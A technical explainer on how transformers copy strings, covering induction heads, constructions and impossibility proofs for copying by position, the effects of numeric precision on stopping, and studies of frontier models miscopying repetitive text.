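A head that matches a single token is of little use on a string of 0s and 1s, where every token has occurred many times. Trained models can also match longer sequences. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied why GPT-2 small has so many seemingly redundant induction heads and found that some specialize in long matching prefixes and others in short ones.

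Jelassi and colleagues show how a transformer could match long runs of tokens. Their two-layer construction matches the last $m$ tokens (an n-gram). The first layer collects those tokens into one vector using a positional encoding called Hard-ALiBi. Some heads can attend only to the last one, two, three or more tokens, depending on the head, with no penalty inside that window. The remaining heads have no positional encoding.

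A windowed head that gives equal scores to everything it can reach returns an average. Write $h_t$ for the average of the last $t$ token vectors at position $i$. Then

$$(t+1)\,h_{t+1}-t\,h_t=x_{i-t}.$$

For example, subtracting twice the average of the last two tokens from three times the average of the last three leaves only the token two places back. Subtraction can therefore pick out an exact distance, which ALiBi's penalties cannot do.

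The feed-forward network of the first layer then assembles three things at each position:

- a key made of the $m$ tokens before it
- a query made of the latest $m$ tokens, including its own
- a value, which is its own token

In the second layer, a single head without positional encoding compares the current query with all keys. A full match scores $m$ and any other key scores less, so with large enough weights nearly all the attention goes to the token after the matching run. Jelassi and colleagues call this hashing, because each run of tokens is located by a compact code.

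The first $m$ copied tokens have no full run to match yet, so the construction uses position lookup for them. It tags each of the first $m$ positions after the start token and after the copy marker, then matches the tags. The windowed heads can assign these tags because the start token or copy marker is still within their window.

The width of the network grows in proportion to the window length $m$, and each token added to the window allows a larger increase in string length when the alphabet is large. If the bound $L^2D^{-m}$ on the chance of a repeat is held fixed, one more token multiplies the possible string length by $\sqrt{D}$, which is about 5 for letters and 1.4 for 0s and 1s.

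To find out whether training produces something similar, Jelassi and colleagues trained a 12-layer Hard-ALiBi transformer on random letter strings. They tested it on strings in which they had overwritten one run of letters with a copy of another, so that the same run appeared twice, usually followed by different tokens. Accuracy fell only when the duplicated run was five tokens or longer. The model's overall copying accuracy was also close to that of a perfect five-token matcher.

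Two features of the setup favored this outcome. Hard-ALiBi is designed for matching, and six of this model's 16 heads in each layer had windows of one to six tokens. The training strings also rarely required matching more than five tokens, because the chance that any five-token run repeats among 50 random letters is at most about one in 5,000.

### How often is a match false?

The guarantee for this construction lapses as soon as a run of $m$ tokens repeats, and how often that happens depends on the string. Suppose the tokens are independent, and let $a$ be the probability that two of them agree. Two windows of $m$ tokens that don't overlap then agree with probability $a^m$. A source string of $n$ tokens has $n-m$ windows besides the right one, so at each step of the copy the expected number of false matches is about

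$$(n-m)\,a^m.$$

In a binary string where one symbol has probability $p$, two tokens match with probability $a=p^2+(1-p)^2$. The table gives results for 1,000-token strings with four proportions that Wen and colleagues use in their test strings.

| Probability of the commoner symbol | Chance that two tokens agree | False matches with a 10-token window | Window that brings false matches to 0.01 or less |
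|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 17 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 4 | 22 |
| 0.85 | 0.745 | 52 | 39 |
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 365 | 115 |

In the last row, two windows of ten tokens agree with probability $0.905^{10}$, or about 0.37, and there are 990 candidates.

The formula ignores windows that overlap the correct one. This makes no difference for uniform strings, but in skewed strings overlapping windows match more often, because a long run of the common symbol still matches after a shift of one place. With the 115-token window, these overlaps add about 0.1 false matches, and reducing the total to 0.01 takes a window of about 160 tokens.

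A false match doesn't always cause an error, because the token after it may be the right one anyway. This happens half the time in the uniform string. It usually happens in the skewed string too, but the errors there fall on the rare symbol. Suppose the last ten copied tokens are all the common symbol. That window has nearly 600 false matches, and the common symbol comes next after about 95% of them. A head that weights them equally will predict the common symbol even when the source has the rare one, which happens about 30 times in a string of 1,000 tokens. Such a head would get most tokens right but almost never copy the whole string exactly.

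Even 0.01 false matches per step is too many for exact copying, because the errors accumulate over the steps. The bound from Jelassi and colleagues requires a window of 27 to keep the chance of any repeat below 1% in a uniformly random string of 1,000 tokens. Their construction uses roughly one first-layer head for each token in the window, so a window of 115 would need more than 100 heads, whereas Llama-3-8B has 32 per layer. A deeper model can avoid this limit by passing tokens along over several layers, but it would have to learn that solution in training.

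### Verbatim and semantic copying

On ordinary text, transformers can copy whole words as well as individual tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head that does this. They studied four models with seven to eight billion parameters: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

To find attention heads that copy whole words, researchers wrote prompts in which a random token sequence appears twice, with a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing", after the first occurrence. They also made a corrupted version of each prompt by replacing its first half with other tokens, which left nothing to copy. They then took one head's output from the intact prompt, just before the word would be repeated, and inserted it into the corrupted prompt. If this raised the probability of the word's second token one step later,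 the head was probably copying the whole word. To find heads that copy single tokens, they used random tokens instead of words and measured the probability of the next token.

The two scores picked out largely different heads. When Llama-2-7b was about to copy "windowpane", the token heads attended to "window", the next token, while the heads that Feucht and colleagues call concept heads attended to "ane", the end of the word.

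They then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with their averages and tested the models on lists. Each prompt gave ten items, followed by a second list that the model had to continue. The second list held the same items, their English translations, their synonyms or antonyms, or capitalized versions. In Llama-2-7b the results were as follows:

| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
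|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Unaffected | Accuracy drops |

Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, while removing token heads from Pythia-6.9b gave less clear-cut results.

English words can still be copied when either the token heads or the concept heads are removed, because both kinds can copy them. Copying nonsense tokens depends on the token heads, since these tokens have no meaning for the concept heads to carry. The same should hold for strings of 0s and 1s. This could help explain why a model can quote prose reliably but miscopy a list of digits. The experiments identify what each kind of head carries, but they do not test how either kind finds the position to copy from when the text repeats.

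With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy, changing "in many cases have caught myself" to "have caught myself many times". Llama-3-8b, when asked to copy a short Python loop, produced the equivalent one-line list comprehension.

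## Can a transformer copy by position at all?

Induction heads explain how transformers copy by matching local context, but not whether they could copy by position instead. If the architecture could not represent position lookup, training could not prevent errors on repetitive strings.

Copying is a trivial computation. Guo and colleagues show that a constant-depth circuit can do it for any fixed context length. The position of the delimiter determines which source token comes next, and the circuit only has to output that token. A transformer has a harder task because the same weights must work for every length. Theorems about copying differ mainly in whether the model must copy all strings of any length or only those up to a chosen maximum.

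### One attention head cannot do it

Wen and colleagues first consider a very simple model with one attention head, a shift-invariant encoding such as RoPE, and a linear readout. The model sees the source and the tokens correctly copied so far, and it succeeds if it gives the right next token a probability above one half at every step. It does not have to stop at the end. They prove that no such model copies all binary strings of up to five tokens.

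The proof is by contradiction. The readout turns the value of each token $x$ into a push $\Delta_x$, which is positive if it favors predicting 0 and negative if it favors 1. The model predicts 0 exactly when

$$\sum_{j\le i} e^{s_{ij}}\,\Delta_{x_j}>0.$$

The softmax denominator is missing because it is always positive and so cannot change the sign.

Now compare two inputs of the same length that both end in a 0, where the correct next token is 0 for the first input and 1 for the second. The sum must be positive for the first and negative for the second, so the first minus the second is positive. Under a shift-invariant encoding, a token's contribution depends only on its identity, its distance and the last token, so every place where the inputs agree cancels. Let

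$$w(d)=e^{f(d,\,q_0,\,k_0)}\Delta_0-e^{f(d,\,q_0,\,k_1)}\Delta_1$$

be the difference between having a 0 and having a 1 at distance $d$ from a final 0. A place where the first input has a 0 and the second a 1 adds $w(d)$ to the difference, and the reverse subtracts it.

Wen and colleagues apply this to two pairs of strings. As before, $b$ is the length of the delimiter.

| Source strings | Token to predict | Correct answers | Requirement |
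|---|---|---|---|
| 00010 and 01000 | 2nd | 0 and 1 | $w(b+4)>w(b+2)$ |
| 100 and 001 | 3rd | 0 and 1 | $w(b+2)>w(b+4)+w(1)$ |

The printed proof mistakenly omits the term $w(1)$, and without it the two requirements immediately contradict each other. The term is needed because, when the model predicts the third token, it has already copied "10" in one case and "00" in the other, so the inputs also differ one place before the end. If a 0 pushes the prediction toward 0 and a 1 pushes it toward 1, then $w(1)$ is positive and the requirements still contradict each other. But the definition also allows a head in which both tokens push the prediction the same way with different strengths. For such a head, $w(1)$ can be negative, which makes the two requirements compatible.

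Strings of six tokens close the gap without any assumption about the pushes:

| Source strings | Token to predict | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 001100 and 010000 | 2nd | $w(b+5)>w(b+4)+w(b+3)$ |
| 1001 and 0010 | 3rd | $w(b+3)>w(b+5)+w(b+2)+w(1)$ |
| 000 and 101 | 3rd | $w(b+4)+w(b+2)+w(1)>0$ |

The three strict inequalities can't all hold, because adding them gives the same total on both sides. The printed argument therefore doesn't quite prove the impossibility for five tokens, but it holds for six.

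Intuitively, when the model predicts the second token, every source token after that one is irrelevant, so the place farther back has to outweigh the nearer ones. When the model predicts the third token, the first source token is even farther back and is now irrelevant too, so its large weight has to be cancelled, which only its copy, one place before the end, can do. The copy would have to cancel $w(b+4)$ for a source of three tokens and $w(b+5)$ for a source of four, but the first line of the table forces those two weights too far apart for it to cancel both.

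This theorem does not cover all one-layer transformers. Its proof drops the denominator, which works for a single head but not for several, because each head has its own denominator. A feed-forward network after the head could also do more than add up contributions. The theorem doesn't cover absolute encodings either, because their scores need not be shift-invariant.

### Two layers are enough

Wen and colleagues then construct a two-layer transformer that copies by position. Its first layer uses RoPE, and its second has no positional encoding. The construction needs at least two anchor tokens on each side of the source string, in the fixed prefix and in the delimiter.

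The construction stores a token's index as the ratio between two attention weights:

1. In the first layer, each source token attends to the last two prefix tokens, and each copied token attends to the last two delimiter tokens. All other tokens have much lower scores and get practically no weight. The delimiter's scores are higher than the prefix's, so the copied tokens ignore the prefix even though they can attend to it.
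2. Within each pair of anchors, one has a constant score. The other, the reference anchor, has the same score plus $\sin(r\beta)$, where $r$ is its distance from the current token and $\beta$ is a slow rotation speed. The ratio of the two weights is $e^{\sin(r\beta)}$, which grows steadily with $r$.
3. The head returns a blend of the two anchors' values in that ratio. A normalization step then sets every vector to the same length, so its direction alone encodes $r$.
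4. In the second layer, the query from the last token matches the source token whose vector has the same ratio, and the head outputs that token.

The construction gives the source and copy sides matching values of $r$ by using a different anchor for each. On the source side, the anchor is the last prefix token, so the *k*-th source token has $r=k$. On the copy side, the anchor is the second-to-last delimiter token. The model predicts the *k*-th copied token from the position just before it, which is *k* positions after that anchor, so $r=k$ there too.

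The 8-token example from the first section had A₂ at position 2, the source at positions 3 to 10 and B₂ at position 12. The model predicts the fifth copied token from position 17, five places after B₂. The fifth source token is at position 7, five places after A₂. These two distances match for a source of any length, so the model never has to compute *n*. RoPE supplies only relative distances, but the model can use distance from a recognizable token as an index.

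The cost of this method grows with length. To keep the ratio increasing throughout, the construction sets $\beta=\pi/(4L)$ for a maximum length $L$. The ratio then rises from 1 to only about 2 whatever $L$ is, and the second layer needs larger weights to separate ever smaller differences. If $\rho$ bounds the norm of all the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), the model copies every string up to length

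$$L=\frac{\rho^2}{1000\log\rho}.$$

The limit is about 10,900 tokens at $\rho=10{,}000$ and about 870,000 at $\rho=100{,}000$. No fixed set of weights removes it. With bounded weights, the attention on any one token shrinks in proportion to $1/L$ as the input length $L$ grows, and eventually the right token no longer stands out.

Wen and colleagues assume exact arithmetic here, and the construction needs high precision. With a maximum of 10,000 tokens, the ratios at neighboring positions differ by less than one part in ten thousand. They trained their own language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 128 values from 1 up to 2. A model that stored the ratio as a single number in this format could distinguish roughly 130 positions. It might do better by spreading the index over several pairs of entries with different rotation speeds, but the theorem does not cover that design.

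The construction also differs from standard RoPE, which rotates every pair of entries, because its large constant scores are in a pair that does not rotate. Like the one-layer theorem, it does not cover stopping.

### Why rounding makes it hard to stop

Stopping is the hard part when a string consists of one repeated token, because the model can't determine from local context how many tokens it has copied. Guo and colleagues include the end marker in the task and require a single model to copy every string up to a maximum length *N* and then stop.

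The repeated tokens in such a string all have the same value vector, so moving attention from one to another doesn't change the head's output. Guo and colleagues point out that RoPE and ALiBi change the attention weights but leave these vectors identical. A first-layer head's output can therefore depend on the length of the run only through the share of attention that goes to some other token, such as the start marker.

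Without a positional encoding, a head that scores all tokens equally still provides the counting signal described earlier, a weight of $1/t$ on the start marker. In exact arithmetic, this weight keeps falling as $t$ grows, but bfloat16 keeps only eight significant binary digits. If the computer adds up the softmax denominator from left to right in this format, the sum stops growing at 256, because adding 1 gives 257, which needs nine digits and rounds back to 256. The start marker's weight then stays at 1/256 whether the run has 300 tokens or 3,000. In 32-bit arithmetic, the same sum would stop growing at about 16.8 million.

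Guo and colleagues prove that this can freeze the whole model. They consider transformers whose only position signal is a bias added to the attention score, where the bias depends on distance and becomes constant beyond some distance. For a query deep inside a run of identical tokens, a head adds up three stretches of text:

- the prompt and the first tokens of the run, which contribute the same amounts to every later query
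- a long middle stretch of tokens with identical vectors and the same bias, where the sum has stopped changing
- the last few tokens, which are near enough for the bias to vary but always stand at the same distances from the query

Adding one more token to the run only lengthens the middle stretch, so the head's output stays the same bit for bit. The next layer therefore also receives a long run of identical vectors, and the same argument applies to it.

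With numbers of $p$ bits, a sum of identical terms stops changing after at most $2^p$ additions. If the biases in layer $\ell$ become constant at distance $n_\ell$, the prediction of a model with $D$ layers stops depending on the length of the run after at most

$$\kappa=\sum_{\ell=1}^{D}\left(n_\ell+2^p\right)$$

tokens. Suppose the model has to copy a run of $L$ tokens, with $L$ greater than $\kappa$. After $L-1$ copies the right output is one more copy, and after $L$ copies it is the end marker. The model makes the same prediction in both cases. If it completes the copy, it goes on repeating the token until it runs out of context. If it outputs the end marker after $L$ copies, it would already have done so one copy too early. More heads or larger vectors do not help, because the threshold depends only on depth, precision and the distances at which the biases level off.

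| Encoding | Does the proof apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NoPE | Yes | There is no bias |
| ALiBi, with the slope added once per step of distance | Yes | Rounding eventually stops the penalty from growing |
| Hard-ALiBi, with windows of at most $2^p$ tokens | Yes | The mask is the same everywhere outside the window |
| ALiBi, with the slope multiplied by the distance | No | The penalty keeps growing |
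| RoPE | No | Position acts by rotating queries and keys |
| Sinusoidal | No | Identical tokens get different vectors |

The result in the second row depends on an implementation detail. In bfloat16, a penalty that grows by 1/256 per token reaches 1 at a distance of 256 and stays there, so ALiBi computed this way gives all tokens farther back the same penalty. The T5 bias, which is the same for all distances past a limit, also fits the definition, although Guo and colleagues do not list it.

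For a 32-layer NoPE model, the general threshold is about 2.1 million tokens in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and 8,192 in 8-bit. This is a worst case, so a model can freeze much earlier, as the example with 256 shows. However, the proof assumes that the computer adds the terms one at a time from left to right. Adding them in pairs would avoid the problem in the example, because 256 + 256 is exactly 512. Guo and colleagues leave open whether the argument extends to other ways of adding.

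Low precision does not by itself prevent copying. In the same paper, they construct a two-layer transformer that rotates the values, and it copies and stops correctly with far fewer bits. Rounding also does not explain every failure of this kind. Their trained models with RoPE, sinusoidal encodings and directly computed ALiBi also failed on long runs, although the proof does not cover any of the three.

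### Strings of any length

Length generalization in the strict sense requires more than copying up to a maximum length. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang and colleagues study which tasks allow it. They describe algorithms as programs in C-RASP, a small language based on counting. At each position, a program can count the earlier positions that meet some condition, and compare and combine these counts. An extended version can also test position by checking the remainder when a token's index is divided by a fixed number, or whether a token is a fixed number of places back.

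Huang and colleagues prove that, under an idealized model of training, transformers generalize to longer inputs on any task for which a program exists. If the program uses no position tests, the guarantee holds even for transformers with no positional encoding (NoPE).

There is a program that copies any string whose tokens are all different, and it works like an induction circuit. No program copies all strings if tokens can repeat.

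A rough calculation shows why. The tests for fixed offsets reach only a limited distance, so for a long string the program must get almost all its information about the source from counts. Ten counts over 100 tokens can take at most $101^{10}$ combinations of values, about $10^{20}$. There are about $10^{30}$ binary strings of length 100, so many different strings produce the same counts, and the program cannot reproduce them all. Any larger fixed number of counts has the same problem at longer lengths, because the number of strings grows exponentially with length while the number of count combinations grows only polynomially. The calculation does not rule out copying strings of distinct tokens, because their alphabet must be at least as large as the string is long, and the program can keep separate counts for every token in it.

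*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) finds that repeated tokens also cause problems in a simpler task than copying a whole string, in which a model has to output the token that follows a given query token. If the query token occurs only once in the text, an induction circuit solves the task, so the guarantee applies. If it occurs several times and the model has to use the last occurrence, no program exists for the task, even with the position tests.

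These results fit the two-layer construction, whose weights grow with the maximum length. A model can have weights large enough for strings of 10,000 tokens without having an algorithm that works at every length.

The guarantee also doesn't directly cover ordinary training. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that the framework concerns whether a sequence of transformers, trained on longer and longer inputs, converges to the same underlying algorithm. An ordinary training run produces a single model, trained for example on strings of up to 100 tokens. Still, Huang and colleagues report that transformers in their experiments generalized on the tasks that have a program and not on those that lack one. Their guarantees cover absolute encodings and NoPE, but not RoPE.

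### What the rotations of RoPE add

*Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that use fixed-precision numbers and one set of weights for inputs of every length. It measures what a model can do by the formal languages it can recognize, meaning the sets of strings it can tell apart from all other strings. Earlier work showed that NoPE models of this type can express exactly the conditions built from statements such as "some earlier token is an *a*", combined with *and*, *or* and *not*. Such a model can check whether an *a* has occurred, but not whether the token just before the end is an *a*.

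The effect of RoPE depends on whether its rotations ever repeat. Jerad and colleagues prove that if every pair of entries returns to its starting angle after a whole number of tokens, the model gains only the ability to compute the remainder when a token's index is divided by a fixed number. This lets it check, for example, whether a string has even length. The model again uses an anchor, comparing the rotation at the current token with the rotation at the start marker, which never moves. Jerad and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason why trained models put so much attention on the first token.

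Even these models cannot copy strings of every length. The conditions they can express describe only regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize. Such a machine cannot check whether an arbitrarily long string has been copied correctly, because it would have to store the whole string.

Standard RoPE differs because its angles never repeat exactly. Jerad and colleagues do not fully describe what the model can do in this case, but they prove that it can attend to the token a fixed number of places back if that token's score exceeds every other score by enough that the softmax rounds all the other weights to zero. This takes a gap of about 17 in float16 and about 104 in float32. Standard RoPE therefore lets the model look back by fixed offsets within a limited range, but not look up arbitrary positions.

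Their experiments agree with this. They trained transformers on small formal languages and measured the longest inputs the models still handled perfectly. With specially constructed repeating rotations, models generalized to longer strings on tasks that need remainders, such as recognizing strings of even length. With standard RoPE, they did not, at any of the seven values of the base $\theta$ tested. Standard RoPE beat NoPE at six of the seven values on a language that depends only on the immediately preceding token, but did worse at all seven on one that requires finding a token anywhere earlier in the text. RoPE thus helped with short fixed offsets and hurt access to distant text. These tasks did not include copying, so the results are only indirect evidence about it.

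### Explaining the failures of deep models

A model with dozens of layers has enough depth for the two-layer construction, since the other layers can pass their inputs on almost unchanged. Wen and colleagues chose their rotation speeds to suit the proof and did not show that the standard speeds work equally well. Despite this gap, lack of depth is no longer a plausible explanation for copying errors. The remaining candidates are length, precision and training, and each would produce a different pattern of errors.

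If length is the cause, a model should copy repetitive strings correctly up to about the longest ones in its training data and fail beyond that. If precision is the cause, errors should start once a run passes a certain length, and running the same weights in higher precision should change that length. Neither cause predicts errors on short repetitive strings within the training range. The theorems don't imply that a deep RoPE model must fail on a string of a few hundred tokens, so errors there suggest that the cause is what the model learned in training. Wen and colleagues similarly attribute the preference for matching to training rather than to expressivity alone.

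Depth does not explain that preference either, because the standard induction circuit also takes two layers. But its first layer only has to learn to attend one token back, and the resulting circuit is useful on almost any text. The first layer of the position circuit has to learn to turn distances from particular anchors into a finely graded code, which doesn't help until the second layer can decode it.

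## How often do frontier models miscopy repetitive text?

Two studies published in 2026 tested whether leading commercial models can copy a string that fits easily into their context window, the amount of text they can process at once. Both measured exact-copy accuracy and found that the models often fail when the text is repetitive. Wen and colleagues queried five models between June 11 and 14, 2026. Guo and colleagues published results for four models in October but do not say when they ran the tests.

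| | Wen and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.5 |
| Text to copy | Strings of two symbols, periodic lists of numbers | Lowercase letters: random, in blocks, or one letter throughout |
| Length | 128 to 4,095 symbols, 200 to 500 numbers | 30 to 3,000 characters |
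| Reasoning | Off for DeepSeek and Qwen, low for Gemini, not stated for GPT and Claude | Off for DeepSeek and Qwen, low and medium for Gemini, none and medium for GPT |

### Two-symbol strings and lists of measurements

Wen and colleagues used two kinds of binary string. They built the first, called recursive-flip, by starting with one random symbol and repeatedly replacing the string *s* with *s*, a random symbol and *s* again. Starting from 0 and drawing 1, 0 and 1 gives 010, then 0100010, then 010001010100010. A string of 4,095 symbols made this way consists of the same run of 2,047 symbols twice, with a random symbol in between. A model that copies by matching would need a window of more than 2,000 tokens to tell the end of the first run, where the middle symbol comes next, from the end of the string. For a random binary string of 1,000 tokens, a window of 27 is nearly always enough.

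In the second kind, called imbalanced, each letter is an *a* with probability 0.95 and otherwise a *b*. A string of 1,000 letters has about 50 *b*'s, so copying it mostly requires getting the length of each run of *a*'s right. For each kind, Wen and colleagues drew 50 strings from each of five length ranges, from 128 to 255 symbols for the shortest to 2,048 to 4,095 for the longest.

In the third test, which resembles office work, the models received a comma-separated series of sensor readings and had to return it as a Python list. Wen and colleagues simulated nine kinds of signal, including a pendulum, a sawtooth and a pulse train, and rounded the values to two decimals. They generated one cycle of 2 to 10 values and repeated it until the list had 200, 300, 400 or 500 entries, with 50 lists of each length. A 500-entry list contains 50 to 250 cycles. A model that copies by matching gets the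 next value right if its matching window covers a whole cycle, so the hard part is stopping after the right number of cycles.

All the models failed on a substantial share of the inputs. The accuracy of every model fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%. (The same charts show small models with a two-dimensional encoding doing much better, but those models had been fine-tuned on copying.)

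Wen and colleagues think accuracy may decline with length because the models learned a copying rule that works only for certain lengths. The decline alone is weak evidence for this, because exact-copy accuracy falls with length even if the error rate per symbol stays the same. At the longest length, 50% accuracy corresponds to only about one error in 5,900 symbols if errors are independent.

The imbalanced test also has a flaw in its instructions. Wen and colleagues put spaces between the letters so that each letter would be a single token, but their system prompt told the models not to add spaces inside the sequence. A model that dropped the spaces to comply would have written unbroken runs of *a*'s, which tokenizers usually merge into longer tokens, so it would no longer have been copying token by token. The scoring ignores spaces, so the scores would not show whether this happened. The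 recursive-flip test avoids this problem because its strings contain no spaces.

### More repetition at the same length

A further experiment separates repetition from length. Wen and colleagues drew a random block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 letters from *a* and *b*, repeated it until the string was 1,000 letters long, and then flipped each letter independently with probability *p*. (This is the definition in their appendix. Their main text swaps *p* and 1 − *p*.) A block of *m* letters survives unchanged with probability $(1-p)^m$, so a lower *p* leaves more exact repetition in the string. They kept only the settings in which more than 30% of blocks should survive:

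| Block length | *p* = 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 81% | 66% | 52% | 41% | 32% |
| 6 | 89% | 74% | 53% | 38% | – | – |
| 8 | 85% | 66% | 43% | – | – | – |
| 10 | 82% | 60% | 35% | – | – | – |

In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus each copied 800 strings, 50 for each of the 16 settings. For all three models and all four block lengths, accuracy fell as the share of intact blocks rose.

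This is better evidence for context matching than the decline with length, because every string has 1,000 letters from the same two-letter alphabet. At *p* = 0.02, the string is a short block repeated many times with about 20 exceptions, so it is far easier to describe than a string with 250 exceptions. If the models failed because complicated strings are harder, they should have copied the more regular strings more accurately. A model that matches local context does worse on regular strings, because almost every match points to the regular pattern and the model misses the exceptions.

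The random choice of blocks adds some noise. One in eight blocks of 4 letters is all *a* or all *b*, which turns the string into a long run with scattered exceptions. This can't explain the whole effect, because accuracy also fell for blocks of 10 letters, and only one in 512 of those is constant.

### Long runs of one letter

Guo and colleagues placed each string between a dollar sign and a period, added a colon as the cue to start, and instructed the models to output only the string. They tested lengths of 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 characters in three conditions:

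- random lowercase letters
- blocks that each repeat one random letter, with an average length of 101
- a single letter repeated throughout

The conditions overlap at short lengths. At 30 characters, about three-quarters of the block strings consist of a single letter because the first block fills the string. At 3,000 characters, a block string has about 30 blocks.

Each model setting was tested on 750 strings, 50 for each length and condition. Accuracy was almost perfect on random strings but fell on long runs, where the models often produced too many letters or stopped too early.

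The most detailed figures are for Qwen3.5 with reasoning mode off. When Guo and colleagues asked it to copy 300 *b*'s, it returned 79,984 characters, about 267 times as many as it should have. It probably stopped only because they capped the output at 20,000 tokens, since 79,984 characters would be 19,996 tokens if Qwen3.5 writes four *b*'s per token. Given two other strings of 300 identical letters, it stopped early on one and returned nothing for the other.

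Empty answers were common on repetitive strings:

| Condition | Empty answers from Qwen3.5 | Share of 250 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 0 | 0% |
| Blocks of repeated letters | 43 | 17% |
| One letter throughout | 69 | 28% |

One would expect a model that can't tell how much of a run it has copied to overrun or stop early. Empty answers are harder to explain this way. A model can find the first letter of the string without knowing its place in the run, because that letter comes right after the opening dollar sign. A random server fault is also unlikely, since it would have affected some of the random strings too. Repetition evidently triggers the empty answers, but the cause could be in the model or in the software that serves it.

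### Could something else cause these errors?

Tokenization, the most obvious alternative explanation, shortens the run a model has to copy but doesn't remove the difficulty. Tokenizers merge repeated characters. The OpenAI tokenizer that Guo and colleagues examined turns 300 *b*'s into 75 tokens of four letters each, and two extra *b*'s add one shorter token at the end. This would make counting letters much harder, but a model can copy tokens without knowing how many letters they contain. It still has to produce 75 identical tokens and then stop.

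Wen and colleagues avoided the issue by choosing symbols that each form one token. In the recursive-flip test, they used single digits for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus and the triples 000 and 111 for the other three models. The models still failed on these strings, so merged characters can't be the only cause.

A stronger objection is that the studies made limited use of reasoning. A model that reasons before it answers could, for example, split the string into numbered pieces and check its copy. Wen and colleagues switched reasoning off for two models and set it to low for a third. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at two reasoning levels each, so the levels can be compared on the same strings, but the overrun and the empty answers described above all come from a model with reasoning disabled. The two studies therefore mostly measure copying in a single pass, which is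 the relevant case for how attention finds the next token. They are weaker evidence of how accurately the same model would copy with more reasoning, or how accurately an agent would copy if it could run a copy command.

Decoding, the step that turns the model's probabilities into text, can also cause copying errors. Many systems discourage loops by lowering the probability of tokens that have already appeared. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that a rule against repeating any earlier sequence of *n* tokens can prevent exact copying altogether. Guo and colleagues ruled out the most common of these controls, the repetition penalty, for Qwen3.5 by setting it to 1, which disables it. They also set the temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of tokens, to 0 for every model except GPT-5.5. Wen and colleagues did the same but do not mention repetition penalties.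 Neither group could rule out hidden controls on the providers' servers, though a control that suppresses repetition would shorten runs rather than extend them to 80,000 characters.

Every request that Wen and colleagues made returned a valid response within three attempts, so failed requests do not explain the errors they report. Formatting mistakes explain few of them, because the scoring for the Python task compares only the numbers. The result also does not depend on one phrasing, since they drew the instruction for each list at random from ten wordings. Guo and colleagues also scored leniently. They stripped quotation marks, spaces and introductory phrases, and if an answer had several lines of lowercase letters, they scored the line closest to the right length.

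Another possible explanation is that the models miscount. For a string of one repeated letter, this is hardly a separate explanation, because a model can stop at the right place only if it tracks its position in the run or the number of tokens left. For recursive-flip strings the distinction matters, because a model can either jump to the wrong one of two similar passages or follow the right passage and stop at the wrong point. Exact-copy accuracy doesn't distinguish these errors. The position of the first wrong symbol would help to separate them, since a model misled by a false match should go wrong where the two passages diverge.

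Attention sinks, the disproportionately high attention that models pay to the first token, may also contribute to failures on long runs. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) linked them to a failure in which models asked to repeat a single word often drift into unrelated text. Qwen3.5's overrun was different, since the model kept producing the right letter. Attention sinks are also a less natural explanation for errors on strings that mix two symbols, but neither copying study tested for them.

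### How far the scores reach

With 50 trials, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so small differences between models could be due to chance. Even a model that copied correctly in all 50 trials could have a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The broad pattern does not depend on such small differences, because accuracy in the repeat-structure test moved in the same direction for three models and four block lengths.

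The scores are also specific to the model versions tested. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family on July 9, 2026, according to Futurium's *Beyond Benchmarks*, less than four weeks after Wen and colleagues finished their runs. Guo and colleagues still used GPT-5.5 in their October paper, so neither set of results shows whether GPT-5.6 or later models copy repetitive text more reliably. Guo and colleagues have published their code and the recorded answers, so others can repeat their test on newer models and check where each copy went wrong.

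## Is the encoding or the training data to blame for the shortcut?

Experimenters can separate the effect of the encoding from that of the training data by training small models from scratch and changing one while keeping the other the same, which isn't possible in tests of commercial models.

### The same encodings on different data

Wen and colleagues trained small transformers only on binary copying, with source strings of 1 to 100 tokens. Some models had one layer with two attention heads, and others had twelve layers with twelve heads each. The models used RoPE, ALiBi, the hybrid RNoPE, or no positional encoding (NoPE).

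One set of models trained only on uniform strings, in which each token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. These models copied new uniform strings perfectly but did poorly on other kinds, such as strings made up mostly of one symbol.

Context matching would produce this pattern. In a string of 100 tokens drawn uniformly at random, a 20-token window has less than one false match per 10,000 steps of the copy, so a model that matches context makes almost no errors. If one symbol has a probability of 0.95, the same window has about 11 false matches per step.

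But a model that looks up positions could also score poorly on unfamiliar strings, if its attention weights happened to depend on the mix of 0s and 1s and that mix changed. So Wen and colleagues conclude only that the models "may have learned a context-based algorithm". A sharper test would plant a duplicated run in an otherwise uniform string, as Jelassi and colleagues did with letters.

They then trained on imbalanced strings, drawing the probability of one symbol for each string from seven values between 0.05 and 0.95. After enough training, the models copied almost everything within the trained lengths, including recursive-flip strings, which did not occur in training. (The proof that one layer cannot copy doesn't apply to the one-layer models here, because it covers a single head and they had two.) The encodings had not changed, so the data had changed what the models learned.

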